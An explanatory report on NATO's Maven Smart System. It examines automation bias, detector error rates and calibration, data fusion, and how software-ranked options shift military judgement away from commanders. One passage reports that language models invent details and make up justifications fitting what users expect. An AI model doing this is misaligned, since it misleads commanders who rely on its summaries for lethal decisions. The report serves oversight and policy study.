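# AI Decision Support in NATO Command: Automation Bias and Meaningful Human Control

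## How NATO commands its forces and where AI is now used

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Since 2025, its operational headquarters have used Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), a decision support system from the American company Palantir. The software analyses data and suggests an assessment or action, which a person may accept or reject. Staff officers use it to work out what an opponent is doing and which of their own units could respond. In a war, they would also use it to identify targets.

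People still make the decisions, but a machine's suggestion can change how they make them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. An officer with this bias may approve a suggestion that a colleague using a paper map would have rejected. This puts at risk what is usually called meaningful human control, which is control by people who have the time, understanding and power to change what a system does or leads to. Knowing who decides what in NATO, and with whose forces, helps show where automation bias and meaningful human control matter.

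### Who decides what

The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government has a seat, is NATO's main political decision-making body. It works by consensus, as does every committee and working group below it, according to NATO. One government can therefore hold up a decision by objecting.

Before the Council authorises an operation, it routinely asks the Military Committee for advice. Each country sends a senior officer to the committee, usually a three-star general or admiral, except Iceland, which has no armed forces and sends a civilian. According to NATO's *Military Committee*, the members turn the Council's political decisions into military direction. In a crisis they also advise on whether to use force and on the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may use it.

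The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) then runs the operation. He heads Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and runs all Alliance operations, and he answers to the Military Committee. The post traditionally goes to an American who also commands US forces in Europe. The US President appoints him, the Senate confirms him and the Council approves him, as NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* explains. General Alexus Grynkewich of the US Air Force has held the post since July 2025. His headquarters, Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), is near Mons in Belgium.

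Three joint force commands sit below SHAPE, in Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in Virginia. "Joint" means that one commander directs forces from several services at once, such as an army corps and an air wing. Each command plans and conducts operations in its own geographic area, from peacetime through to war, so its commander would run a campaign there from day to day. Alongside them, three component commands advise the joint commanders and direct the land, sea or air part of an operation: Allied Land Command in Izmir, Allied Maritime Command in Northwood and Allied Air Command in Ramstein.

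In February 2026, NATO members agreed that Europeans would lead all three joint force commands and Americans all three component commands, with handovers spread over several years (NATO, 2026). General Nick Perry took command of Joint Force Command Norfolk on 24 September, becoming the first British officer to hold the post (NATO, 2026).

### Forces on loan

NATO's member states own nearly all of the aircraft, ships and weapons it uses, and lend them to the alliance. The rules for doing so can vary from country to country, according to NATO's *Military organisation and structures*.

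Full command covers every aspect of operations and administration, and no NATO commander receives it. *AJP-01*, the Alliance's top-level doctrine, states that full command "exists only within national services". A nation instead transfers either operational command or operational control. Operational command lets SACEUR assign missions to a unit, reassign it and use it anywhere in his area. Operational control is narrower and lets a commander direct a unit to specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place, and only under a strategic plan that the Council has approved. The commander also cannot split the unit unless the nation that provided it agrees. For example, a commander with operational control of a German brigade could send it to hold a river line that appears in the plan, but could not detach its artillery and assign it to Polish forces without Germany's consent.

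NATO's *AJP-3*, the doctrine for conducting operations, sets a fixed order for the handover. The Council approves the operation plan and releases an execution directive, ACO issues an activation order, and the nations transfer their declared forces. Each nation may attach national caveats, which are limits on how the Alliance may use that nation's forces or data. The commander who receives the forces needs to know these caveats before planning anything. The soldiers stay under the full command of their own country throughout, including for discipline.

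This matters for decision-support software. A program can correctly identify the German artillery as the nearest and best unit for a task, even though the commander may have no right to order it there. The suggestion is then militarily sound but unusable, and it does harm if nobody notices the problem before the order goes out.

NATO describes command as "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility and accountability in the August 2025 edition of the same doctrine, five months after the Alliance bought MSS NATO. By that definition a program cannot command, but it can shape what information and options the commander sees.

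### Four decisions and one report from a drone

A joint force commander makes four kinds of decision that matter here: assessing what is happening and what it means, choosing a plan, moving forces, and approving targets. To support the choice of plan, NATO staffs prepare several courses of action, each a possible plan with the actions, effects and forces it would need, and the commander selects one.

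Targeting is the process of choosing, checking, approving and striking targets, and assessing the result. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, a target can be an area, a structure, an object, a person or a group of people. The means may be lethal or non-lethal, and the aim may be to change somebody's mind. The United States uses a narrower definition and reserved the right to keep it. The Council authorises targeting, the strategic commander directs it and the joint force command executes it, according to a summary in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue, under the entry *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*. Units at the tactical level, which do the fighting, carry out the strike itself.

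A hypothetical case shows how the four work together. NATO owns five RQ-4D Phoenix drones, which fly from Sigonella in Sicily and carry a radar that can track moving objects on the ground; NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* describes the fleet. Suppose one night a Phoenix detects forty vehicles on a road heading for the border of a Baltic member state, and Brunssum is the responsible headquarters.

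The radar shows the vehicles' positions, speeds and direction, but not whether they are tanks or timber lorries. The crew at the ground station send a short report with the place, time and number of vehicles. Intelligence staff at Brunssum then look for anything else that fits. One ally has supplied a commercial satellite picture of a barracks whose vehicle park has emptied since yesterday, and another has intercepted radio traffic from the same area. The staff then use data fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or databases into one description of an object or situation, in this case "probable tank battalion".

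An officer on the night watch decides that a radar return is worth waking people for. By the time the commander sees it, the report has passed through a ground crew, an intelligence cell, the watch officer and several computer programs. Any of these people or programs may have left out the word "probable". The commander has to use a description several steps removed from the evidence to judge whether the return indicates an exercise, a bluff or an attack.

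Her staff offer two courses of action, to keep watching or to move a brigade up to the river. She prefers the second. If the nation that owns the brigade has already transferred it and no caveat prevents the move, she can order it. Otherwise she has to ask SACEUR, who has to ask the nation. If the column crosses the border and starts shooting, and the rules of engagement allow it, the same forty vehicles may be proposed to her as targets. Staff will check them, she or someone she has authorized will approve them, and aircraft or artillery will strike.

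Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke is the chief of artificial intelligence at Task Force Maven, the small SHAPE team introducing the software. He explained in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that when a nation marks an image "not for targeting", his team can attach a tag that keeps it off the targeting screens. In the invented case, the satellite picture would help to identify the column on the situation map but would not appear when somebody proposed to bomb it. The tag respects the wishes of the nation that supplied the picture, but it also means that the officer who checks the target may see less evidence than the officer who assessed the threat.

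### What the software is for

A headquarters in a real crisis would have thousands of such reports, and some would conflict. In the military sense, big data is data that is too large in volume and comes from too many kinds of source for a staff to read and cross-check by hand in the time it has. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven, complained at a conference in Brussels that "we're drowning with data" (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026).

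The system's first use is to bring scattered information together. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes how the American original combines classified and public sources in one searchable database. A staff officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, data on a possible target or social-media reports of local unrest. The same search once took hours or days across incompatible databases.

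NATO's Palantir software also marks possible targets and troop movements on operators' screens, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian account of a report in *The Times*. It compares which NATO forces are nearest, how long a strike would take and how much fuel it would need, then proposes options. This account is second-hand, but it fits the purpose given by the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the Alliance's technology. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists "intelligence fusion and targeting, battlespace awareness and planning" among the system's uses. Those uses bear on all four decisions in the drone example.

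### In, on and out of the loop

Decision support software only proposes targets, though it is easy to confuse with a weapon that picks its own. In the earlier example of the vehicle column, the system lists the lead tank and notes that a certain artillery battery could hit it. If the officer in charge does nothing, no attack takes place.

Suppose the same headquarters has launched a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and searches for a target. Its makers have programmed it to recognise tanks and dive on them without waiting for human approval. It is an autonomous weapon because, after launch, it selects and engages a target without further human action. With a decision-support system, no strike happens unless a person acts.

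People in this field describe such arrangements by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can approve or stop it. The terms describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself, so the same munition could wait for the crew to confirm each tank, dive unless they call it off within twenty seconds, or carry on alone after the radio link fails.

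Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, because a person must act on the software's suggestion for it to have any effect. A system meets this definition whether that person had ten seconds or an hour to decide, and whether or not they understood what was on the screen. The definition also covers only the step that the person approves. Before a tank appears on an officer's list, the software has sorted, matched and ranked many other things, and no officer approves each of those steps.

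The people in charge of MSS NATO have sometimes suggested that the human role may change. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly with other machines and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome if the fight goes badly. This closely resembles a human on the loop. David told the Brussels conference that his team was moving to connect "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence of steps from spotting a target to striking it. Both men were describing goals, and neither said that MSS NATO fires anything today. But once an approved suggestion can reach a weapon without anyone retyping it, the approval is the only human step between the suggestion and the weapon.

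### How far MSS NATO has spread

NCIA and Palantir completed the purchase on 25 March 2025. It took six months from writing the requirement to acquiring the system, which is remarkably quick by NATO's standards. NCIA expected ACO to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April.

NATO then brought the software into its exercises, starting in May 2025 with STEADFAST DETERRENCE, a large annual headquarters exercise. David called the next one, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, the first real test, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), the NATO body in Stavanger that designs and directs these exercises. STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 was bigger, involving about 8,000 staff over nine days and ending on 13 May. Nearly 550 people at the centre itself used the system (Joint Warfare Centre, *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes*, 2026).

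Describing these exercises, the centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, spoke of software that "automated scripting and opposition forces responses", meaning that it helped to write the storyline and simulate the enemy. That is useful, but it does not show whether commanders make better decisions with MSS NATO than without it, or whether they catch its mistakes.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached what SHAPE calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the Joint Warfare Centre's reprint of a SHAPE release, mentions a letter of 26 June in which NCIA confirmed that the system met all of ACO's requirements. Separately, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the Alliance's classified network. David took this as authority to use it "for everything, including exercises,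 missions, and activities", so it can now be used in real operations. The accreditation covers the protection of classified information, not the quality of the system's suggestions.

Other accounts of the milestone differ from SHAPE's. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, written for the defence publisher Janes, omits the word "technical", as does SIGNAL Media. *Melting the frozen middle*, published by Forces News on 30 November 2026, reports only an "initial operating capability" earlier in the year. It is the most recent account, but it gives no date or document for this claim. This report follows SHAPE's wording, including the word "technical", because SHAPE runs the headquarters that use the system and has a dated letter to support its account.

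The distinction between technical and operational readiness probably matters. NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* treats the two as separate "pillars" of a satellite programme. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new capabilities, declared a system for land forces ready for initial use based on installation, testing and user training. SHAPE's release on MSS NATO covers the platform and its requirements but gives no figure for how many officers have learned to use it well.

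David said in the interview with SIGNAL Media that the system had more than 10,000 users. A reform that took effect in 2012 cut the staff of NATO's permanent command structure to about 8,800, and the Alliance has added headquarters since, so the system has roughly as many users as the command structure has staff. But a user may be someone who plans operations on the system every day or someone who logged in once. David told Forces News that generals and admirals were keen, while many of his own peers, the "frozen middle", would rather stick with PowerPoint.

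Connecting data sources is another unresolved issue. David told the Brussels audience that by June 2026 the task force had connected 15 other systems to MSS NATO in under a year. That is fast, but he did not say how many remain. A missing feed is hard to notice because the map does not mark the gap. If a country's coastal radar is not connected, the sea off that coast looks empty.

In March 2026 the system was running at SHAPE and its subordinate headquarters in Brunssum, and the one in Norfolk was due to start in April or May, according to Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley. He added that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). Two months later the Joint Warfare Centre wrote that all ACO headquarters were "now employing" it, yet SHAPE's release on the June milestone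 still described "further implementation" across all the subordinate headquarters as yet to come. Most likely, every headquarters can open the software and used it in the exercise, but some have yet to build their daily work around it. Forces News reported at the end of November that it was available to everyone in ACO, with a rollout to the rest of NATO still to come.

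## How data from many sources becomes a recommendation

A system like MSS NATO produces a recommendation in several steps. Software collects reports, tags them, matches the ones that describe the same object, searches images for objects, ranks the results, drafts text and puts everything on a map. The order varies, and the image search often comes before the matching. Errors can enter at any step, and the person at the screen can see only some of them.

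Most public information about these steps concerns the American Maven Smart System, and NATO's version may differ in detail. "Maven" can also mean Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and produced computer models that recognise objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which Breaking Defense describes as a spin-off created in 2021, is a platform that displays the output of such models alongside other data. A figure for how well "Maven" recognises tanks therefore describes the models' performance, not that of the platform NATO bought.

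### Collecting and tagging

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its system data from 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. These sources can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The case of the forty vehicles near the Baltic border involved only three.

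Each source has its own format, so the software makes the data comparable by tagging it with the time, place, sensor, classification and any limits the owning nation has set. A small mistake in a tag can cause a large error. Suppose a clerk enters the satellite picture's time as local time and the software reads it as universal time, which is two hours behind local time in a Baltic winter. A column driving at 40 km/h is then 80 km from where the map puts it. The officer sees an exact time and position, and has no reason to doubt either unless she opens the original.

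A record that was correct when written can also become outdated. Preliminary findings reported by Military Times suggest that a record had been out of date for years before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The officer can catch this only if the screen shows the record's date and she checks it.

*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for NATO commanders, describes two ways to handle missing values in the data that feed a model. The team can delete incomplete entries or fill the gaps with estimates, which is known as imputation. Deleting an entry can remove a real vehicle from the data, while imputation can put an estimated speed in a column of measured ones, where it looks like a measurement unless someone has marked it.

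### Matching records of the same object

Data fusion depends on deciding which records describe the same object. Suppose radar detects a vehicle on a road at 02:10, and a drone photographs a vehicle 12 km further along it at 02:25. If they are the same vehicle, it averaged 48 km/h, which is plausible for a lorry on a main road. The software makes many such comparisons, using position, time, speed, direction and sometimes appearance or radio signature, and joins the records that fit best.

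The example also shows how a match can go wrong. If thirty other lorries used that road in the same quarter of an hour, several of them will pass the speed test. A false match merges two vehicles into one, so the system can attribute a command vehicle's radio signature to the lorry in front of it. A missed match makes one vehicle appear as two, so forty vehicles can appear as eighty.

Accurate positions reduce both errors. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces computer-vision models for Maven. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in GovCIO's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that detecting an object is of little use without knowing precisely where on Earth it is.

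A subtler error is to count one source twice. An ally's intercept may arrive directly and then again inside another ally's written assessment. The software then has two records that agree, but their agreement confirms nothing because both come from the same intercept. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in which one platform floods the data stream with readings from a single sensor, and both people and computers give that sensor too much weight.

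By this stage the officer usually sees one symbol in place of several records. A false match may show up as an odd jump in the track, but she will notice the double-counted intercept only if she can list the records behind the symbol and trace each to its origin.

### Finding objects in images

Analysts cannot review all the imagery, so computer vision screens it first. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

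A vision model learns from labelled examples. People mark the objects in thousands of images as, say, tanks, cars or surface-to-air missile launchers, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. The labellers do not need to be specialists. Chochtoulas and colleagues describe a US surveillance wing that asked for volunteers from any background to label satellite images. The trained model produces a position, a category and a score for each object it finds in a new image. On a Maven screen, the object appears inside a yellow box.

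The model can mistake something else for a launcher or miss a real one. An analyst who looks at the picture inside the box can often tell that the "launcher" is a crane lorry, provided the image is sharp enough and she has time. A miss is much harder to catch because there is no box to look at. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for the areas outside their detections, so a patch of forest with no box gets no score for how likely it is to be empty.

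Developers can change the threshold, the score above which the software draws a box around an object. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer launchers but wrongly flags more lorries. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and that person may be an engineer who set the threshold months before the officer used the software.

The level of detail needed also depends on the task. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, notes in *Sensing the Threat* that "tank" is often enough for an intelligence analyst, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson adds that training images detailed enough for this are hard to obtain and keep up to date. A model that is good at recognizing tanks may be poor at telling one type from another.

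### Why two flags in three can be wrong

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 other vehicles. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles. An officer who checks one of these 293 flags at random has about a 32% chance of finding a launcher.

The detector is fairly good and classifies 98% of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, so accuracy alone is not very informative. Most of the detector's flags are false because 2% of the many other vehicles is more than 95% of the few launchers. The share of launchers among all the vehicles is the base rate, and it matters as much as the detector does. If 1,000 of the vehicles were launchers, the same detector would produce 950 true flags and 180 false ones, and a flag would be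 right 84% of the time. With only ten launchers, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right.

Odds make it easier to see what a second detector adds. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A launcher is 47.5 times as likely as another vehicle to be flagged (95% divided by 2%), so a flag moves the odds to 47.5 to 99, which is the same 32%. If a second, independent detector with the same rates also flags the vehicle, the odds are multiplied by 47.5 again, to about 23 to 1, or 96%. The second detector flags 90 of the 95 launchers that the first one found, and only 4 of the 198 vehicles that the first one flagged wrongly. But a commander who waits for both detectors to agree misses ten launchers instead of five.

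All of that gain depends on the two detectors being independent, which means they make their mistakes for different reasons, as a radar and a camera might. Suppose both instead draw on the same faulty record, such as an old database entry that marks a haulage depot as a missile base. If that record causes all the false flags and both detectors follow it, the second repeats the first one's 198 mistakes, and a double flag is right 32% of the time, as before. Even if the shared record causes just one in ten of the first detector's false flags, about 24 false flags survive the second check instead of 4, and a double flag is right about 79% of the time instead of 96%.

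In all of these cases, the officer sees two detectors agree. She cannot tell 96% from 32% by looking at the vehicle's symbol, so she has to know what each detector used.

The real numbers are much larger. NGA receives millions of detections a day (Whitworth, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). Civilian police seem to have met the same problem. In Roseville, California, AI-powered licence-plate cameras flagged vehicles as stolen or used in a felony 1,427 times, and 71% of the alerts were wrong (TechSpot, *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, 2026). Wanted cars are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, though misread plates and out-of-date police lists could also have this effect.

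### What a confidence score means

A detector usually attaches a score to each flag, such as 0.87 or "87%". This score means an 87% chance that the object is a launcher only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 objects that a calibrated detector scores at 70%, about 70 should be what it labelled them.

Nothing guarantees that a model's scores match how often it is right. Many models calculate their scores with a formula called softmax. Suppose the raw outputs for one object are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "tank". Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each output, giving roughly 54.6, 7.4 and 1, then divides each result by their sum. The scores are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. They add up to one, apart from rounding, and look like probabilities, but nobody has counted how often such an object is a launcher.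 *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example in which an image classifier's scores were too close to zero and one, given how often it had been right.

Developers can correct this by running the detector on images whose contents they know and adjusting its scores to match the results. The correction holds only while conditions, including the base rate, stay the same. For example, a developer might test the detector from the launcher example on images in which one vehicle in ten is a launcher, find that 84% of its flags are right, and label them "84%". In a region where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, flags with that label would be right only 32% of the time, even though the detector itself had not got worse.

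An officer sees the confidence score but not the test behind it. She may also have little guidance. Pierson wants computer vision to do the first search by default, but finds limited doctrine for handling confidence scores in operations.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Detectors are brittle, meaning they perform worse on scenes unlike those they were trained on. This happens because training reinforces any pattern that separates the labelled tanks from everything else. If the tanks in the training images all stood on sand, the model may have learned to detect dark shapes on pale ground rather than turrets or tracks. It may then miss a tank in snow, which covers the hull, changes the outline and removes the contrast.

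Chochtoulas and colleagues give the example of a model trained on air traffic at Chicago's O'Hare airport in the 1990s and then applied to Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2010. The model would be of little use there, even though both datasets describe aircraft. Probasco and colleagues make the same point with satellite pictures of flooded buildings, where a model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

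Maven's own models had this problem in early 2022, when American forces in Europe used them to look for Russian units in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, including some of the long line of tanks outside Kyiv, and overnight had the algorithms retrained, which then started to find things. Brittleness can be fixed, sometimes quickly, but someone must first notice it and have new images to train on.

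When a model's detections become unreliable, its confidence scores often do too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of research on the problem, reports that in unfamiliar conditions a model may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data, according to Military Times.

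Recalibrating a detector's scores does not recover the objects it missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies of detectors for self-driving cars. In the first, a detector trained on one set of street images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects. In the second, which used artificially foggy streets, recalibration made the scores better reflect how often the detector was right, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Recalibration also normally needs labelled images from the new conditions, which nobody has in the first days of a war.

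An officer who can see that it is snowing still cannot tell how much the snow has lowered the detector's hit rate. If the snow mainly makes the detector miss targets, the screen shows fewer of them, as it would if fewer were present.

### Published accuracy figures for Maven

According to the most widely repeated figures, Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times printed these figures in 2026, after the start of the war with Iran, but they are Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, probably Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. They describe models from 2024 or earlier, and computer vision has improved since then, so they do not describe what runs at SHAPE today.

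Two earlier figures for Maven's accuracy look contradictory but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that about a week after its first combat trials, Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The first figure may be the share of real objects that the model identified correctly, while the second is a share of its flags. The launcher detector, for example, finds 95% of its targets, but two out of three of its flags are wrong. Kraus also mentions a live raid in which the algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

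The 60% figure has the same ambiguity. Military Times does not say whether it is the share of objects found or the share of flags that were correct, or which objects and sensors the test involved. The gap between 60% and 84% is informative only if the people and the model looked at the same images, which is likely but not stated.

There seems to be no newer public figure. Whitworth announced in May 2025 that NGA had accredited two models, one of them for Maven, against standards that include a "model card" documenting each model, but he gave no error rates. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no numbers. Even an American figure would not be enough for NATO. Task Force Maven's director told AFCEA that the task force has added tools from French, German, Finnish and British companies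 to MSS NATO. Each tool will have its own error rates.

### Ranking

According to CSIS, once the software has a list of objects, it can rank them, and it can also rank possible responding units by distance, strike time and fuel.

Errors from earlier steps carry into the ranking, where they are hard to see. Suppose the software multiplies each target's military value by the detector's score. Target A has a value of 5 and a score of 0.9, which makes 4.5. Target B has a value of 8 and a score of 0.6, which makes 4.8, so B ranks first. But B is in fog, where only 30% of detections with that score are correct. Using 0.3 instead of 0.6 lowers B's result to 2.4, well below A's.

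The officer sees B ranked above A. She could catch a wrong fuel figure by calling the squadron, but to catch an error in the ranking she would need the formula, its weights and data on how accurately the detector works in fog. She is also unlikely to scroll down to the fortieth item, so she may never see a real target that has a low score.

### Drafting with a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn the ranked data into text. In the American system, Palantir's tools let officers ask questions about uploaded documents in plain English and build assistants for particular jobs. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an assistant proposed courses of action. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Manson describes a narrower role for the language models,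 which speed up the steps around finding targets but do not find the targets themselves. According to the Joint Warfare Centre, MSS NATO can run any AI model, including those of France's Mistral and America's Meta.

The typical error here is an invented detail. Language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which Probasco and colleagues call hallucination or confabulation. Given the radar track, the satellite picture and the intercept from the Baltic case, a model might write, "A tank battalion left its barracks last night and is moving towards the border." But the radar could not distinguish tanks from lorries, and no record connects the vehicles on the road with the ones missing from the barracks. The model has filled both gaps with the most likely explanation and left out the word "probable".

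An officer can catch an invented claim like this if each sentence links to its source and she opens the link. An omission is harder to catch, because if the draft leaves out an intercept suggesting an exercise, no link will lead her to it. Asking the model to explain itself is also a weak check. Probasco and colleagues warn that models make up justifications too, which tend to fit what the user expects.

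The wording of a summary affects how much the reader believes it. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version at least lets the commander ask how many cases there were. No test of how often language models make such wording mistakes in military summaries seems to have been published.

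### Showing the result on a map

At the end of this process, the officer sees symbols on a map. One symbol may represent a drone image taken a minute ago, and another a three-year-old database entry that a vision model appeared to confirm. If the designers gave both the same shape and colour, they look equally reliable. An empty area is also ambiguous, because the map looks the same whether the detector missed an object or a radar was not connected.

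The Pentagon's AI chief says the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff had to move detections between those systems by hand, but an officer could see when two screens showed conflicting information. When software resolves such a conflict before drawing a symbol on the display, the officer learns of it only if the designers chose to show it.

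Human analysts still review the labels that the vision models produce, and CSIS describes the process as quick and straightforward. An analyst who clicks on the yellow box around an object can see that the model has mislabelled a crane lorry as a missile launcher, but not that the record is out of date, that the second detector relied on the same source as the first, or that the model missed another launcher two kilometres away.

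## What machine recommendations change in a commander's decision

Suppose the forty vehicles are still driving towards the Baltic border, and the commander at Brunssum has decided to send a brigade to the river but has not chosen which one. Her staff can work that out themselves or start from a list ranked by software. The details below are invented.

In the conventional version, a planning officer brings together the land, logistics and intelligence staff, who ring the brigades to ask how soon each could leave, then check roads, bridges and national caveats. After three hours they show the commander three courses of action. The nearest brigade could arrive first, but half its crews are on leave. The second is further away but ready to go, though the logistics officer warns that it will run short of fuel. The third would arrive late, but moving it would leave no gap elsewhere on the border.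 The commander asks whether engineers could block the bridge instead, and the staff go to find out.

In the other version, software compares twelve brigades by distance, travel time and fuel, and ranks them in under a minute. An officer checks the top three and brings them to the commander twenty minutes after she asked. The nearest brigade ranks first because its readiness record predates the leave. The brigade that would leave no gap ranks ninth because the formula doesn't account for gaps. The list contains only brigades, so it omits the option of blocking the bridge. The commander has her options two hours and forty minutes sooner, and in that time a column driving at 40 km/h covers about 107 km.

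### Less time, more decisions

The most detailed public figures on the time saved come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, software teams had two weeks to build tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

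Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them, so in practice she would read only the few at the top.

Faster planning also lets a headquarters take on more decisions. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, an order that gives a unit a job. With the software, they completed five or six in about the same time during a larger Air Force experiment in May 2026. This is one officer's account, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

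*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the American Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. It reports that army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Twenty people working in parallel would have 72 seconds per decision, but only if all twenty had the authority to decide.

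### Options framed in advance

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force experiments, told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to help present "the highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. A menu also limits what the commander considers. Staff officers have always limited their commanders in this way, and the three slides in the brigade example also left things out.

A commander can ask her officers why they left something out, and one of them will probably remember. With a ranked list, she has nobody to ask unless the headquarters has recorded who wrote the formula. Three headquarters using the same formula would also repeat the same omission and underrate the brigade that leaves no gap, whereas three human staffs would probably overlook different things.

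NATO tested AI recommendations in November 2026, in a wargame at Oxford Brookes University about Russian aggression in the High North. The scenario included an AWACS, a radar aircraft that monitors the surrounding airspace. The software advised moving it higher and further back, away from a Russian bomber and an approaching destroyer and under the protection of a British warship, according to Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*. A commander who reads this advice, which sounds sensible, will probably consider where the aircraft should fly and may not ask whether keeping it in the area at all is worth the risk.

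People can frame the problem themselves and leave the drafting to software. At the same wargame, Captain Justin Cobb, a naval officer, wrote a detailed prompt that set out what he wanted for three military response options. The software returned a six-page warning order, which tells units to prepare for a task, 45 seconds later. Cobb said that the formatting and wording alone would have taken him two days. However, a commander who received only the six pages would not know what Cobb had asked for.

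### Judgement moves to whoever sets up the software

A programmer may have decided that the brigade formula should include fuel but not gaps in the border, but that is a military judgement, as is the choice of a detector's threshold.

In one case from the second DASH experiment, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the U.S. Department of War. For a tool that produces 6,000 recommendations, this would cut the invalid ones from 1,800 to fewer than 600. No commander could correct 1,200 recommendations by reading them, so the engineer who makes the adjustment has more influence on them than the commander does.

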